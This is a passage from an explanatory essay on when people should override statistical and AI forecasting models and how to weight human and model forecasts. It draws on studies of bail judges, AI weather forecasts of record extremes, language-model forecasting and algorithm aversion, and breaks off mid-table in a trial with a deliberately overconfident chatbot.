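### Why a few people may deserve more freedom

Judges in an American city had even more freedom to overrule a model. Before each bail decision, they saw a score for the defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and a recommendation to release or detain. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

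It's hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule an algorithm's score, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Looking only at released defendants would make a judge who detains nearly everyone look better than they are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

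Bail decisions are not pure forecasts, and a judge may release somebody for humane reasons unrelated to risk. Even so, the finding counts against both banning overrides and leaving them entirely to judges. A ban would have lost the improvements the good judges made, while complete freedom let the other nine in ten make the decisions less accurate.

The stocking study gives little support for limiting the right to override to a company's most senior people. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), a summary by the accounting body that commissioned the study, reports that seniority, length of service and perceived competence made no difference to the quality of overrides. Generalists such as sales managers did better than specialists in inventory planning. They had more contact with shop owners and so had local information that the model lacked. The same owners were also a source of bad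 overrides, so the manager has to consider a source's motives as well as its knowledge.

On this evidence, the logistics manager's fifteen years on the route are not enough to justify letting her override the model whenever she chooses. Her contact at the port is a better reason to allow an override, and a scored record of her past overrides would be better still.

### Conditions outside the model's past data

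If the canal closes for the first time in decades, the model has no past sailings that show what happens next. Unprecedented events are rare, so there's little good evidence on how models cope with them, and the natural instinct to trust a person more is largely untested. Weather is an exception, because somewhere on earth it breaks a local record almost every day.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint August 2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several leading AI weather models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They divided the map into small cells and counted a heat record whenever a cell in 2020 was hotter than in any observation for the same month from 1979 to 2017, the period of the training data. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

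Most of the AI models made smaller errors than the European weather centre's physics-based model on 2020 weather overall, but on record-breaking weather the physics-based model beat all of them at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which a record was broken, as if each place had a soft upper limit that the forecasts rarely exceeded. Somebody who read this in 2025 could reasonably have adopted an override rule of adding a degree or two whenever an AI model forecast near-record heat.

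Results from October 2026 show why that rule is risky. If researchers score only the days on which a record fell, a model that forecasts a record every day will never miss one, and its false alarms won't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on the occasions when the forecast itself was above the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang also co-wrote, then counted misses and false alarms together for 2022. Here are its results for heat, scaled to 100 actual records.

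| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

The physics-based model misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (88 / 26). A miss may well be that much worse for a hospital that needs to prepare for a deadly heatwave, but it may not be for a company that shuts its warehouse at every warning. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contained similar amounts of information about coming records. They differed mainly in how readily they forecast one.

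The AI models in the table made cautious forecasts because their developers trained them to give a single number with a small average error. Suppose there's an 80% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 37.2°C. It looks like a failure to foresee record heat, even though the model may have estimated the chance of a record correctly.

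A fairer test uses systems that forecast a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares two AI systems with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based runs for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, compared with between 9% and 21% for the AI systems. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its old record, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based runs made 12 hours earlier, while the AI systems gave a substantial chance to temperatures near the actual one.

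These results cover only one year and one kind of weather, and they depend partly on what counts as a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but share only 317,268. The AI systems did less well when checked against the older reconstruction. They were ahead again when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. They completely missed about half of the records at these stations, while the physics-based runs missed 62% to 63%. The paper leaves open whether AI can forecast unprecedented storms and rainfall.

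The rule of adding a degree or two would now improve some forecasts and worsen others. Three days ahead, record heat was about as common as the better AI system forecast, so raising its forecasts would have made them worse. Record heat was 48% more common than the 50 physics-based runs implied, so those forecasts needed raising. But the single physics-based run in the table forecast too many heat records and needed lowering. Forecasters therefore can't tell which way to adjust a forecast just from knowing that the event would be unprecedented.

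If the canal closes, the manager can look for precedents on other routes, since ships have had to go around closed canals and blocked straits before. Those closures would give her a rough base rate for the delay, and they might show that the detour adds a fixed amount of time to the normal journey. This is a much better basis for an override than the thought that nobody knows what will happen. Precedents from elsewhere may help trained models too. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

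### Whether judgement is more than a shortcut

In all these examples, people did best when they had information that the model lacked. Forecasters disagree about how much human judgement would add if the model had the same information.

Robert de Neufville, who writes Telling the Future, accepts that language models lack the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go, but he now thinks this matters less than he used to believe. In his view, human forecasters often use judgement because the proper analysis would be too difficult or take too long, and an AI agent does not need that shortcut. For a question about the Pope's travels, for example, the agent from Preseen, a company he has worked with, monitored Vatican newsletters. On this account, the manager's sense that December is a bad month is a rough substitute for counting the December sailings, and she should let the software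 count them.

Good Judgment takes the opposite view of the questions its clients bring, which it describes as new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data. It gives the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as an example of human judgement under stress. Futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signalled a stop, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices can't show the same restraint because its forecasts will move whenever the market does.

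That is a fair criticism of systems that follow the market, but it doesn't apply to every AI forecaster. The example is weak evidence that unusual events need human judgement, because the superforecasters succeeded by not reacting to dramatic news, and a simple formula with no input for bank failures would not have reacted either. It is also a single success, chosen by a company that sells human forecasts.

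De Neufville has a commercial interest on the other side, and his evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from tournaments and benchmarks. Their questions have to be precise enough for an organiser to settle, usually within a few months, and many of the decisions for which people want judgement are not like that. He also says that AI agents still fail to read some web pages, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

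The car-parts studies partly fit both positions. Merchants who overrode the software did harm on mature products, where it had years of sales to analyse, and helped on growing ones, where it had less. If AI agents can find and analyse more of the relevant past, people will have this advantage on fewer questions. It may not disappear, because some facts are shared only by telephone and nobody can find a useful precedent for some events.

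A company can test the two views on its own cases by comparing the manager's forecasts with those of a model that has all her notes. If she still does better over a few hundred shipments, her way of weighing the facts adds something. Such a test could take many years for one-off events, so the dispute over those will probably last longest. Until there's better evidence, a company can reasonably let a person override the model on such an event if they can give a specific reason.

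### A written rule

The company should require anyone who overrides a model to write down five things before acting on the new forecast. The manager might write the following about the crane drivers.

| Entry | The manager's answer |
|---|---|
| Reason | The crane drivers plan to stop work on the 28th, and the model has no information about this |
| Source | The port agent, by telephone at 9:10 today; no public announcement yet |
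| Direction | Down |
| Size | From 70% to 22%, assuming an 80% chance that the agent is right and a 10% chance of an on-time arrival if so |
| What would prove it wrong | The cranes are working normally at noon on the 28th |

The reason has to be a fact that someone else could check. "The forecast looks high" does not qualify, and neither does "things are different this time" unless she adds what has changed and how that would delay the ship. If the reason is an error in the data, the form should go to whoever can correct the data. Naming the source lets a colleague ring the agent and shows whether the information came from someone with an interest in the result.

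Recording whether an override raises or lowers the forecast takes one word. If nearly all of a manager's overrides over a year go the same way, either the model has a consistent error that somebody should fix, or the manager has a bias. The company could also ask for stronger evidence when an override goes in the direction the manager would like. At the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, that would have meant more scrutiny of increases.

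The manager should show how she calculated the size of her adjustment, even if the calculation is rough. Since small adjustments tend to do harm and take up time, the company might refuse any change of less than, say, five percentage points. It would have to watch for people who exaggerate their overrides to reach the minimum. An exception makes sense when a small change would alter the decision, for example if the model's forecast were 62% and the break-even point 60%.

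The last entry should test the reason for the override and not just the forecast. Suppose the cranes work normally on the 28th, but fog keeps the ship out of port until the 2nd. The container is late, as the manager predicted, but she was right by luck because the walkout she expected never happened. If she wrote down beforehand what would prove her reason wrong, the company can record the override as lucky when it reviews her decisions, instead of counting it as a success. She can also check on the 28th whether the cranes are working, when there may still be time to change the forecast back.

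Sometimes the only reason the manager can write down will be that 70% feels wrong. She should then spend half an hour looking for a missing fact, a faulty input or a change in conditions. If she finds none, the model's forecast should stand. The company can still ask for her own probability and give it a fixed weight in an average with the model's, because her feeling may reflect something real that she can't put into words.

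## Combining a human forecast with a model forecast

To average the manager's forecast with the model's, the company has to decide how much weight to give each one. Giving all the weight to the forecaster with the better record often wastes information in the other forecast.

### Why a worse forecast can improve a better one

Suppose the company forecasts weekly demand for a part, and actual demand is 200 units. The model forecast 190 and the manager forecast 215. Her error was larger, but the average, 202.5, is closer than either forecast because one was too low and the other too high. The next week demand is again 200, but the model forecasts 190 and the manager 185. The average, 187.5, is worse than the model's forecast because both forecasts were too low.

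Whether averaging improves accuracy in the long run depends partly on the correlation between the two forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0, the manager's error doesn't help predict the model's, and at 1 the two errors rise and fall together. Errors tend to be less correlated when the forecasters use different information, such as when the manager phones customers and the model analyses past orders.

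The size of the errors matters too. If the manager were typically wrong by 100 units and the model by 10, a plain average would be far less accurate than the model alone.

### The best weight

The classic work on setting the weights is Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). It's easiest to start with two unbiased forecasts, whose errors average out to zero. (If the manager's forecasts are 8 units too high on average, the company should subtract 8 from them first.) Let σₘ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the model's and the person's errors, ρ the correlation between those errors, and *w* the weight on the model. The variance of the combined forecast's error is

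*w*²σₘ² + (1 − *w*)²σₚ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσₘσₚ

Splitting the weight helps because the formula squares the weights, so half of an error has only a quarter of its variance. The last term is the cost of errors that go in the same direction. The variance is smallest when

*w* = (σₚ² − ρσₘσₚ) / (σₘ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₘσₚ)

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, the manager's have a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. The best weight on the model is (225 − 30) / (100 + 225 − 60) = 195 / 265, or 74%. The combined forecast's errors then have a standard deviation of 9.0, compared with 10 for the model alone and 9.8 for a plain average.

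| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error of the best mix | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 9.8 | 11.9 |

The plain average beats the model only when the correlation between the manager's errors and the model's is below 0.25. At 0.6, the average is clearly worse than the model alone, and even the best weighting hardly helps. This threshold also depends on how much less accurate the manager is than the model. If her errors had a standard deviation of 18, a plain average would help only if the correlation were at least slightly negative, which is unlikely because she and the model share some information.

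At a correlation of 0.8, the manager's forecast gets a weight of −24%. Her errors are largely exaggerated versions of the model's, so moving the forecast away from hers corrects some of the model's error. This weight is mathematically correct, but it depends on knowing the correlation precisely, so a company without a very long record should use the model alone in this case.

The exact weight matters little. With a correlation of 0.2, any weight on the model between 60% and 85% gives an error of 9.3 or less, and any weight between 47% and 100% beats the model alone.

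### The same rule for probabilities

For a yes-or-no event, Tiwari and colleagues write the combined forecast as

*h* = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

Here *g* is the forecast the company already has, *f* is the one it might add, and λ is how far to move from *g* towards *f*. If *g* is the manager's forecast and *f* is the model's, λ = 0 keeps her forecast, λ = 1 replaces it with the model's, and λ = 0.5 averages the two.

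The best λ depends on what happened in past cases when the two forecasts disagreed. Suppose the model's forecast was always either 20 points above the manager's or 20 points below. Ships arrived on time 6 points more often than she had forecast when the model was above her, and 6 points less often when it was below. The model therefore differed from her in the right direction, but by more than three times too much. Moving her forecast 6 of the 20 points toward the model's would have corrected it best, so λ is 0.3. For the late container, the combined forecast is 40% + 0.3 × 30 points = 49%.

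More generally, let *d* = *f* − *g* be the disagreement and *e* = *g* − *y* the error of the existing forecast, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If B(*g*) is the existing forecast's Brier score and E stands for an average over all cases, the combined forecast scores

B(*g*) + 2λE[*de*] + λ²E[*d*²]

This is lowest when λ = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²], and the improvement is then E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]. In the example, E[*de*] is −0.2 × 0.06 = −0.012 and E[*d*²] is 0.04, so the improvement is 0.0036. If the manager's own Brier score is 0.200, the mix scores 0.196 and the model alone scores 0.216. The model therefore improves her forecasts even though it is less accurate than she is.

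The score is a symmetrical curve around the best λ, so the model is more accurate than the manager only if the best λ is above 0.5, and a plain average beats both only if the best λ is between 0.25 and 0.75. In the demand example, the plain average likewise stopped helping once the best weight on the model reached 75%.

A weighted average can also be too cautious when the human and the model have different evidence. Suppose half of all ships arrive on time. The manager knows that the weather is good, which alone would justify a forecast of 70%. The model has found that the port is quiet, which alone would also justify 70%. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the chance given both is about 84%, but any weighted average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Combined forecasts therefore often need adjusting away from 50%, and the company can use past results to estimate by how much.

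### Weak models that improved strong forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues tested these ideas on 4,974 settled yes-or-no questions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and, for questions about data series, standard statistical models. Four openly available language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, forecast the same questions without using search or seeing the existing forecasts.

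The best of the four language models had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. Mixing all four models with the existing forecasts gave 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Dropping the language models because they were less accurate would have lost this improvement, which is about as large as the gain from removing a five-percentage-point error from every forecast.

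The method fits a separate set of weights for each source of existing forecasts, using only questions that had settled before the forecast date. If a source has few settled questions, the method moves its weights towards those fitted to all sources together. With 50 settled questions, the two sets of weights count equally. Finally, the method recalibrates the result. Using a single set of weights for every source gave an improvement of only 1.91%. More complicated methods, including one that accounted for the forecast's time horizon and how much the models disagreed, were not significantly better.

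The models added most where the existing forecast drew on few people. Within each market or crowd platform, Tiwari and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by how many people took part or how much they traded. The language models together received an average weight of 20% in the group with the least participation, then 15%, 8% and 3% in the group with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the improvement from adding the models was too small to distinguish from zero. A likely explanation is that a large crowd has already used most of the information a language model could add, but the study didn't vary crowd size experimentally, so other differences between the questions could be responsible.

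In another test, the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. Their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the benefit of combining their forecasts with the existing ones fell by 53%. The correlation between the two sets of forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, which suggests that the models partly copied what they saw. A company that judged the models only by their own accuracy would have preferred the version that added less to the combined forecast. If the company wants the model as a second opinion, it should leave the manager's number out of the prompt, though it can still include the facts she has.

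In the same data, past accuracy was a much better guide than stated confidence to when to give a model more weight. The models' stated confidence was no better than guessing at predicting the questions on which a language model would beat the existing forecast (AUC between 0.46 and 0.50), while an estimate based on their past results had an AUC of 0.68.

These results come from a backtest, so they carry the usual risk of leakage. Tiwari and colleagues also ran a final check on 1,173 later questions they had set aside. The improvement was similar, at 0.0023, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so it could have been due to chance. They estimate that a reliable check would have needed about 1,800 separate events, and theirs had 947. The main finding is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The models tested could not search, and one that reads the news might add more.

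### Adding a forecaster to a market price

Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater built an AI forecaster that does use search. They combined its forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The market scored 0.111, the forecaster 0.126 and the mix 0.106. The best weights were about a third on the forecaster and two-thirds on the market, although the confidence interval for the forecaster's share ran from 12% to 47%. The questions come from 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

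A third is much more than the 3% that the models without search received on the questions with the most participation. The two studies used different questions, but the difference makes sense if a system that researches each question finds information the market has missed.

The result was different on 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, where the forecaster alone scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mix 0.079. The fitted weight on the forecaster was 87%, but 76 questions are too few to estimate the weight well, and the confidence interval ran from 42% to 100%. On questions left out of the fitting, the mix did slightly worse than the forecaster alone. Both results come from the company that built the system, and nobody has repeated them independently.

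### Letting a second person break ties

Companies often need a yes or no instead of a probability. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple rule of that name for this on six sets of earlier data. A person and a model decide separately. Their decision stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides. For the container, the model's forecast favours waiting and the manager's favours the flight, so the company would ask a colleague of hers, who should decide without knowing either choice.

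If each person is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*mp*

The three terms cover the ways to reach a correct decision: the first person and the model are both right, both people are right and the model is wrong, or the first person is wrong but the model and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model 75%, the rule is right 80.5% of the time. That is better than both the model alone and a majority vote of three people, which is right 78.4% of the time. The rule also needs only 1.4 people per decision on average, while the vote needs 2.4 if the third person votes only to break a tie. But if the model is right 85% of the time, the rule is right only 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

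In practice, people's errors are not independent, and the rule was less accurate than the model alone in all six datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis and forecasts of criminal rearrest. This was true even where the model was only slightly better than the people. The rule was still 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

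Two of the datasets concern world events. One comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which compared people with statistical time-series models on geopolitical questions and tested whether people forecast better when they could see the models' predictions. Berger and colleagues used 52 of its questions and 111 people who had not seen the models' predictions. The tie-breaking rule beat the majority vote by about 10 points. The people agreed with one another far more than with the model, so the model's forecast added new information and asking two more people added little. The other dataset has 422 questions from ForecastBench. On these, the rule beat the majority vote by about 4 points using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model.

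Tiwari and colleagues cite the competition as an example of a hybrid system that improved on its sources. This doesn't contradict the reanalysis, because the two use different rules. The tie-breaking rule turns every forecast into a yes or no, so forecasts of 61% and 99% count the same, while a weighted average keeps the difference. The tie-breaking rule is most useful when a law or company policy requires a person to approve each decision, because it always meets that requirement and takes people little time. When the company is free to choose, the evidence favours the model alone or a weighted average.

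### A tournament in which people added nothing

The clearest case against combining human and model forecasts comes from a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer. The people and models all saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words each.

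About twenty language models each compared every pair of 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, while three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. Each ranking was scored by its rank correlation with the money the projects actually raised, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one.

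The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the managers' joint ranking 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Weighting the best model and the best investor equally gave 0.67, which was better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone. No other mix of people and models beat the best model.

The reason is the same as in the demand example. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the results and *r*₁₂ with each other, an equal mix has a correlation of about

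(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*₁₂))

The mix's score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the model's ranking and the investor's. An equal mix would have beaten the model only if that correlation had been below about 0.29. Fitting the weights would not have helped, since the best mix would have given the investor's ranking only about 4% of the weight and left the score at 0.74. The investor was much less accurate than the model, and the model's ranking already captured most of what the investor got right.

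By contrast, two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.74 and 0.71 separately and 0.77 when mixed equally. By the same formula, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.77 with each other, so they were more alike than those of the model and the investor. Mixing them still helped because the two models were almost equally good, although with only 30 projects the gain could easily be luck.

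The tournament is good evidence that adding a person can make a forecast worse, but it doesn't show that people generally have nothing to add. The investors had no information that the models lacked, and they could not call anyone. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold where information is richer. The evidence is also thin, since the gap between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, and the second round, on 26 other projects, tested only the models.

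The best model is also an unfairly hard standard, because nobody knew before the results that it would be Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average correlation was only 0.51. An equal mix of a typical model and the best investor would have improved on that model as long as their rankings had a correlation below about 0.77, though the company would also have had to know which investor was best. Models that did well in the first round tended to do well in the second, but the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.54. Choosing one model and ignoring everyone else is therefore riskier than it looks afterwards.

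A company should also choose the weights in a combined forecast to reduce the errors that cost it money. An investor who can back only five projects needs to find the biggest successes, but loses no money by ranking two failures in the wrong order. The managers' joint ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with only 50% for the best investor's top five.

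### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

Language models may not give independent opinions, even when different companies developed them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a forecasting crowd.

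If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is a single forecaster's variance multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ) / *N*

With a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging any number of similar models reduces it by at most about 12%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters would reduce it by 32%. After the first model, a person, a market price or a statistical formula is therefore a better addition than a second language model, if it is reasonably accurate.

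Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors must come from chance, so it does not mean that they share 77% of their mistakes. Spiro measures an error as the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both gave the right probability every time would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical. Clearer evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging the three forecasts keeps this bias, so the company has to measure and subtract it.

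People who consult the same model may also start to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the language models' predictions, but they also moved towards the right answer. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and the crowd was much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. The question remains open, especially for offices where most people are less experienced forecasters.

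Suppose five colleagues each ask the same chatbot about the container and then move their own forecasts halfway towards its answer. Half of the chatbot's error will remain in their average, and adding more colleagues who do the same will not reduce it. If the chatbot missed a strike notice, their agreement will look like strong evidence even though none of them has checked for a strike. People tend to move towards a model's forecast once they see it, so the company should collect their forecasts first and then add the model's forecast once, with a weight the company has chosen.

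### Choosing a rule from the history available

To fit a weight, the company needs past cases in which both the manager and the model made a forecast. If there are few such cases, fitting a weight can make the combined forecast worse, because the weight partly reflects luck. Estimating one weight from *n* cases raises the expected squared error by roughly the best mix's average squared error divided by *n*.

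In the probability example, the best λ was 0.3 and the best mix scored 0.196. A plain average uses a λ of 0.5, which adds 0.04 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.0016 to the score. Estimating λ from *n* shipments adds about 0.196 / *n*, which falls below 0.0016 only after about 120 shipments. After 100 shipments, the estimated λ would still have a standard error of about 0.22, so the company could not tell whether to give the model no weight or most of it.

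Forecasts of quantities need fewer cases, because each outcome shows how far off both forecasters were. In the demand example, with errors of 10 and 15 units and a correlation of 0.2, a fitted weight should beat a plain average within about ten weeks. If the manager's errors were 11 units instead of 15, a plain average would be almost as good as the best possible weighting, and a fitted weight would need more than 100 weeks to beat it. These figures hold only if the cases are independent and nothing changes in the meantime, so a cautious company should wait longer.

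A plain average is therefore a sensible start when there is little shared history and no strong reason to think one forecaster is much better. The manager and the model should also have at least partly different information. A plain average needs no data to set the weights, and nobody can adjust them to favour their own forecast. Before the company has enough cases to fit a weight, it can check roughly whether one forecaster's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large as the other's. If they are, a plain average will probably be less accurate than the better forecast alone.

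Once there are a few hundred shared cases, the company can fit weights, but it should test them on later cases not used in the fitting. Until then, it can blend the fitted weight with the starting weight, using the formula that Tiwari and colleagues apply to sources with little history. The fitted weight gets a share of *n* / (*n* + 50), where *n* is the number of shared cases, and the starting weight gets the rest. If the starting weight on the model is 50% and the fitted weight is 30%, the company would use 40% after 50 shipments and 34% after 200. The same approach works for separate kinds of question, such as winter and summer sailings, which may each have only a few cases. Tiwari and colleagues are more cautious at the start, and keep the existing forecast unchanged until at least 150 questions have settled.

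Sometimes the company shouldn't combine the forecasts. If one forecaster is much less accurate and sees only what the other sees, like the investors in the venture tournament, the company should use only the better forecast. A model that can't search also adds little to the price in a busy market. If the manager has overridden the model's 70% because of the crane drivers' walkout, her 22% already takes the model's forecast into account. Averaging the two would give 46%, which counts the model's forecast twice and undoes part of her adjustment for the walkout.

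When there is no news of a strike, the company needs only a rough idea of the right weight to decide what to do about the late container. It would book the flight at any weight on the model below two-thirds, including the 50% of a plain average and the fitted weight of 30%.

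## What people do when shown a model's forecast

A company can combine forecasts by a fixed rule, or it can show the manager the model's forecast of 70% and let her enter her own number. If she believed 40% beforehand and now enters 52%, she has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the model, or 40% of the way. Psychologists call this share the "weight on advice". It is the same as λ in the formula for combining probabilities, but the company can calculate λ from past results, while the manager chooses her weight by feel.

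People misjudge how much weight to give a model's forecast. They abandon good models after a mistake or two, and they also accept bad forecasts they could have caught.

### Losing faith after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies on when people reject a model. In one, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts.

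One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw the model's results for 15 applicants, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose to be paid for either their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, with one choice covering all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

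People who had watched a model forecast chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found this in five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants, although the model beat the human forecasters in all five. In one study, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts instead of the participant's own. The researchers call this avoidance of the model "algorithm aversion" and attribute it to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

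People can lose faith in a model that is clearly better than they are, because they will still beat it often. In the earlier example of weekly demand, the model's errors had a standard deviation of 10 units and the manager's 15, with a correlation of 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the manager will be closer to the truth in about 37% of weeks, or five or six weeks out of 15.

### Preferring a model's advice to a person's

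*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, which appears to conflict with evidence that people avoid algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after being advised that the answer was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some were told the advice came from other people, and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of 415 people's earlier guesses.

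In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved their estimates 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs and when 286 predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to guess the result, and those researchers expected algorithm aversion.

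The advice about the photograph was almost perfect, so both groups should have moved nearly all the way towards it. "Appreciation" here means only that people underweighted the algorithm's advice less than they underweighted advice from other people. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people typically moved 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway would usually have been more accurate.

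The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in what people had seen and what they were choosing between. Participants in the photograph experiment never learned whether the algorithm had been right, whereas aversion appeared in people who had watched a model make errors. Among Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no results, more chose the model than chose a human forecaster. People also seem to prefer a model to another person's advice more clearly than they prefer it to their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose between forecasters, the preference for the algorithm was weaker if the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

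The manager might therefore take a new model's 70% more seriously than the same number from a colleague, then stop using the model in March after it gets two ships badly wrong. Her experience could also lead her to give the model too little weight. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

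### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. If the manager reads "70%" before she has thought about the shipment, she may start from there and, after weighing the evidence, adjust only to 60%, although the same evidence would have led her to 40% on her own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. A manager with this bias would accept the 70% without opening the article about the port.

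Either error is hard to tell from sensible behaviour, because a sensible person also moves towards a good forecast. To identify a mistake, researchers need to know how good the advice was, or supply bad advice deliberately and see who follows it.

People don't always follow a model's forecast. In Chouldechova's study, hotline staff relied less on the risk score when it was wrong. In Spiro's study, for every 10 points between the Metaculus crowd's forecast and the language models', the crowd moved at most about 0.7 points towards the models (the upper end of the confidence interval), after allowing for its movement towards the truth. However, some of these forecasters may never have consulted a model.

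### A trial with a deliberately bad assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested bad advice on a larger scale in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December, and 991 completed the study properly. Participants could consult a chatbot throughout. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, then a new and leading model, which was told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another had the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts. None of the chatbots could search the web.

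The table shows each group's average error, so lower numbers are better. Because the questions use different units, the researchers trimmed extreme errors and then divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on that question.

| Quantity | Weak chatbot | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
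| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in a day | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
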